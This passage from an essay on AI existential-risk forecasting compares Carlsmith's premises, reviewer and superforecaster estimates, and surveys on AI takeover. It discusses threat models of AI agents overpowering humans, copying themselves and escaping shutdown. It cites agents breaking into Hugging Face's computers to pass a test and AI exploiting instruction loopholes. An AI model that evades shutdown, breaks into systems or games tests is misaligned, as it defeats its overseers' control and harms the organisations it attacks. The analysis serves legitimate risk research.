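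The same exercise suggests that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources humans now have. Freitas-Groff stresses that this is much larger than the risk of extinction. But this share is not the probability of a takeover, because an AI industry could manage a fifth of the economy on its owners' instructions, and a group of AI agents with a much smaller share could control an army.

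Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's comparison with a new one. Freitas-Groff replies that the comparisons still show which assumptions lead to high or low estimates. People who think AI will resemble humans arriving among other animals should be more worried than people who think it will resemble earlier inventions.

Historical cases show that a small group can take control from a much larger one. They are also good evidence that takeover isn't certain, since about half of coups fail even though the plotters choose their moment. The success rate of past attempts can't be used to estimate how often AI agents would make one. If there were a 2 percent chance of a serious attempt and it succeeded as often as a coup, the risk of takeover would be about 1 percent. Unlike the attackers in any available reference class, AI agents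 can copy themselves in minutes, which raises the estimate, and run on computers their opponents own, which lowers it.

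## What forecasters estimate and what their numbers assume

Many researchers have published their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine these odds. There have been no AI takeovers to count, so every estimate rests partly on judgement. Anyone who gives an estimate also has to judge how powerful AI agents would be relative to the people resisting them, even if they don't state that judgement.

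### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, Carlsmith split his argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI agents that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
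| 3. Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some agents seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but the revised report still has the old figures for the separate premises.

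The fifth premise contains the estimate of power. The argument assumes by this point that misaligned agents exist and have already done enormous damage, and the remaining uncertainty is whether people can stop them. If the other five probabilities stay the same, the total is 0.128 times the probability of the fifth premise. The total is 1.3 percent if that probability is 10 percent, and 11.6 percent if it is 90 percent. Even at 100 percent, the total would be only 12.8 percent, because the other premises could still be false. To reach a total of 10 percent by changing only the fifth premise's probability, Carlsmith would have had to raise it from 40 to about 78 percent.

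We can roughly convert a probability for this premise into a power ratio. If the ratio and the threshold are each uncertain by a factor of ten, as in the earlier hypothetical calculation, a 40 percent chance of disempowerment corresponds to a central estimate of the ratio a little under half the threshold. Carlsmith did not calculate a ratio, and his 40 percent also accounts for factors the ratio leaves out, such as whether humans might later regain control.

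His main reason for doubt is that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of disempowering everyone. People might respond to early failures by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power. But AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from accidents, or safer systems might be too weak to compete with dangerous ones. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

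### How reviewers rated the fifth premise

Carlsmith's employer collected reviews of the report from twelve people, several of them philosophers. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave the fifth premise only a 20 percent chance, and Carlsmith replied at length. The table shows the ten reviewers who gave a specific figure. Its last column combines each reviewer's answer on the fifth premise with Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five.

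| Reviewer | Chance of disempowerment (premise 5) | Reviewer's overall estimate | Overall, with Carlsmith's other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.06% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 50% | 12% | 6.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Neel Nanda | 64% | 9% | 8.2% |
| David Wallace | 75% | 2% | 9.6% |
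| Eli Lifland | 80% | 30% | 10.3% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 11.6% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 65% | 12.2% |

A low overall estimate doesn't imply a low estimate of AI agents' power. The software engineer and Wallace both gave 2 percent, but neither did so because they expected humans to win a conflict. The engineer thought that agents would very probably win once they had done a trillion dollars of damage, but gave only a 10 percent chance that they would get that far. Wallace's estimate was low largely because he doubted that anyone could build such agents by 2070.

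Aschenbrenner expected rivals to keep AI agents in check. For example, he described China as a very misaligned agent, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, that other countries still manage to contain. Misaligned AI agents would face other AI systems, including cyber defence programs. If necessary, the American navy could stop chip shipments and missiles could destroy data centres. He also found it implausible that every country would put the same or very similar AI systems in charge of its military.

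Carlsmith replied that AI systems could restrain one another while humans lost power to all of them. He imagined several powerful systems, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. None would rule the world, but humans might be unable to compete with any of them. To stay competitive, people would need either AI agents they could trust or some other advantage, such as control over chips. He thought such an advantage would be a temporary fix, if it worked at all, because misaligned agents would keep improving. And if nobody knew how to build trustworthy agents, using one misaligned agent against another would require giving it more resources and freedom.

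The comparison with China is reassuring only while the countries opposing it are strong and united. For AI, that depends on what share of the systems is hostile and how useful the rest would be to humans. Carlsmith explains in his reply how competing AI systems could still disempower people, but he does not show that this is likely. Levinstein also wanted more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned AI, and to the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily.

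Nate Soares, who put the total above 77 percent, doubted that people would get many useful warnings. He thought an AI system could do great damage and still lose only within a narrow range of capability. If he is right, people would have time to learn from such failures only if AI systems gained power slowly.

### Why superforecasters gave lower numbers

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid Good Judgment $231,000 for superforecasters to review his report. In September 2022, 21 of them answered separately. Their probabilities for the fifth premise ranged from 0 to 70 percent, and the median was 13.5 percent. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. By May 2023 the median was 5 percent. Carlsmith compared the group's final answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

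| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such agents are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They expected people to build powerful agents that are hard to align, but also to contain them. The product of their probabilities is about 25 times lower than his. The fifth premise contributes most to the difference, because they gave it 5 percent and he gave it 40 percent. By the same conversion as before, 5 percent corresponds to a power ratio about 200 times below the threshold, and Kokotajlo's 95 percent corresponds to one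 about 200 times above it. The two implied ratios therefore differ by a factor of about 45,000.

The sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly an ethical question. Superforecasters gave it only a 40 percent chance, so some of the disagreement about risk is not about whether AI agents would overpower humans.

People also give different answers when they multiply the probabilities of the premises than when they estimate the total directly. The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their medians. One individual gave six answers that multiply to 0.4 percent but an overall estimate of 15 percent. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44 percent, and he gave 65 percent overall. Forecasters may fail to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, or hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100 percent.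 Either mistake makes the product too low, and adding premises increases the error. Soares preferred to start from survival, which might also require several things to go right. If it required five, each with an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones (an invented example), the chance of survival would be only 33 percent.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly. He found the superforecasters' written arguments unpersuasive and noted that their record is less proven on long-term questions. That is a reasonable defence, but he also accepted that their low numbers should make him somewhat less worried if higher ones would have made him more so.

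### What surveys ask

The largest disagreements have come from two projects described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. One was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast various dangers and tried to change one another's minds. One participant later said their group had barely argued.

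The second project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023), brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers found the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism movement, so the results show how committed opponents disagree, not what experts in general believe. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

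In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The newest survey in the table dates from February 2026 and has 59 respondents. They had all attended the same event and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, so they are not a representative sample either.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
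|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | The same | 12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | Sceptics | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | Concerned participants | The same | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
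| Event survey, 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The AI Impacts result shows how much the wording matters. Researchers gave a median of 5 percent when asked whether AI would cause such an outcome. A different group gave 10 percent when asked whether it would happen because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely.

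The estimates depend even more on how the outcome is defined. Matthews (2024) explained in Vox that the sceptics and concerned participants were forecasting extinction or an extreme collapse, in which the population fell below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, and stayed there for at least a million years. A world in which AI agents ruled eight billion healthy, wealthy people would not count, so the sceptics' 0.12 percent is not an estimate of the chance of takeover. Freitas-Groff makes a similar distinction, placing the risk of existential catastrophe somewhere between the chance of extinction and the share of resources that AI would control.

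None of the questions in the table is about relative power. The closest question from the Forecasting Research Institute was when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Yet both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed widely about how long AI would take to turn that ability into control.

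Some sceptics expected AI to have limited physical capabilities and many tasks to remain that only humans could do. They also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants compared AI to a more intelligent species arriving among less intelligent ones. The question about displacement is ambiguous. If people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully served them, forecasters might disagree about whether AI or humans were the primary force.

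### The record so far

Forecasters have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. Training GPT-4 probably cost around $60 million, although that figure is uncertain. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

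This record is a good reason to expect capable agents sooner than these forecasters did, but it is weaker evidence about whether such agents would win. Raising the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65 to 100 percent would increase his total only from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. Faster progress could also make the later premises more likely by giving people less time to prepare, but benchmark scores don't measure the size of that effect.

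More capable AI could help both hostile AI and the people opposing it. In an invented example, a million hostile AI workers face two million people and three million AI workers helping them. If every AI worker is as able as a person, the power ratio is 1/5, or 0.2. If AI workers turn out to be three times as able, it rises to 3/11, or about 0.27. Without any AI on the human side, the same difference in ability would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 1.5. Underestimating benchmark scores could therefore cause a small or large error in the power ratio, depending on which side the other AI helps.

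Forecasters also get regular feedback on their benchmark forecasts, whereas nobody has seen the result of a war between humans and AI agents. Participants in the 2023 project seem to have recognised this, since they did not expect AI's near-term economic effects, or progress in many of its capabilities, to change their views of the risk much. Sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or the development of lethal technologies. One of the project's best questions was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to that question was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

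A reader of the project's results suggested that the concerned side relies on long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with the past, while sceptics can simply point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another reader agreed that this was probably why, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This is a serious objection to confident predictions of disaster, because an argument that fails to persuade people chosen because they predict well is probably not good enough to rely on.

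### How much of the estimate anyone has measured

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* helps check which parts of these estimates rest on observation. In 2023, Hadshar found strong experimental evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in their instructions and strong conceptual arguments that some would seek power, but no public examples of AI systems seeking power in a misaligned way. The attack on Hugging Face has since made the evidence more worrying, because agents broke into the company's computers against OpenAI's wishes, though they did it to pass a test.

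Most of that evidence bears on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. The review concentrates on whether AI systems will be misaligned and seek power. The estimate of relative power belongs to the review's other two steps, which concern AI systems' capabilities and the consequences of their power-seeking. Tests have since measured some of the relevant capabilities, but forecasters still rely almost entirely on judgement to estimate whether those capabilities would lead to the disempowerment of humanity. Better evidence for misalignment therefore doesn't by itself make a forecaster's estimate for the fifth premise more reliable, whether that estimate is 5 or 95 percent.

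### Questions that would test the power ratio

Forecasters could learn more from questions about contests between people and AI agents that end within a few years. Here are three possibilities:

1. Before the end of 2028, will AI agents working without human help take over a simulated company network in at least half of ten or more public trials, against professional defenders with AI tools and an equal budget?
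2. Before the end of 2028, will any AI agent keep running for 30 days on computers outside its developer's control after the developer has tried to shut it down?
3. If researchers test whether AI agents will join an unauthorised attack proposed by other agents, what share will refuse and alert a human in the first such results published before the end of 2028?

The network trials would be a small version of the earlier proposal to test teams of agents against teams of people. The organisers would have to publish every result so that nobody could report only the impressive ones. The shutdown question would test how well people can remove an escaped agent. A "yes" would be strong evidence that people sometimes fail to remove escaped agents, but a "no" would be weak evidence of safety because they might never detect the most successful ones.

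Testing whether AI agents would join an attack would help researchers estimate both the hostile share and how many AI systems would help humans. The test should give agents a working way to report what they see and include models from rival companies. Agents that recognise the test might behave better than they would in a real attack, so the result could be too reassuring.

Before the results arrive, forecasters should say how each possible answer would change their probability that power-seeking agents would disempower humanity. For example, a forecaster might now put that probability at 40 percent and think the attackers have an even chance of winning the network trials. If a win would raise the forecast to 55 percent, a loss must lower it to 25 percent.
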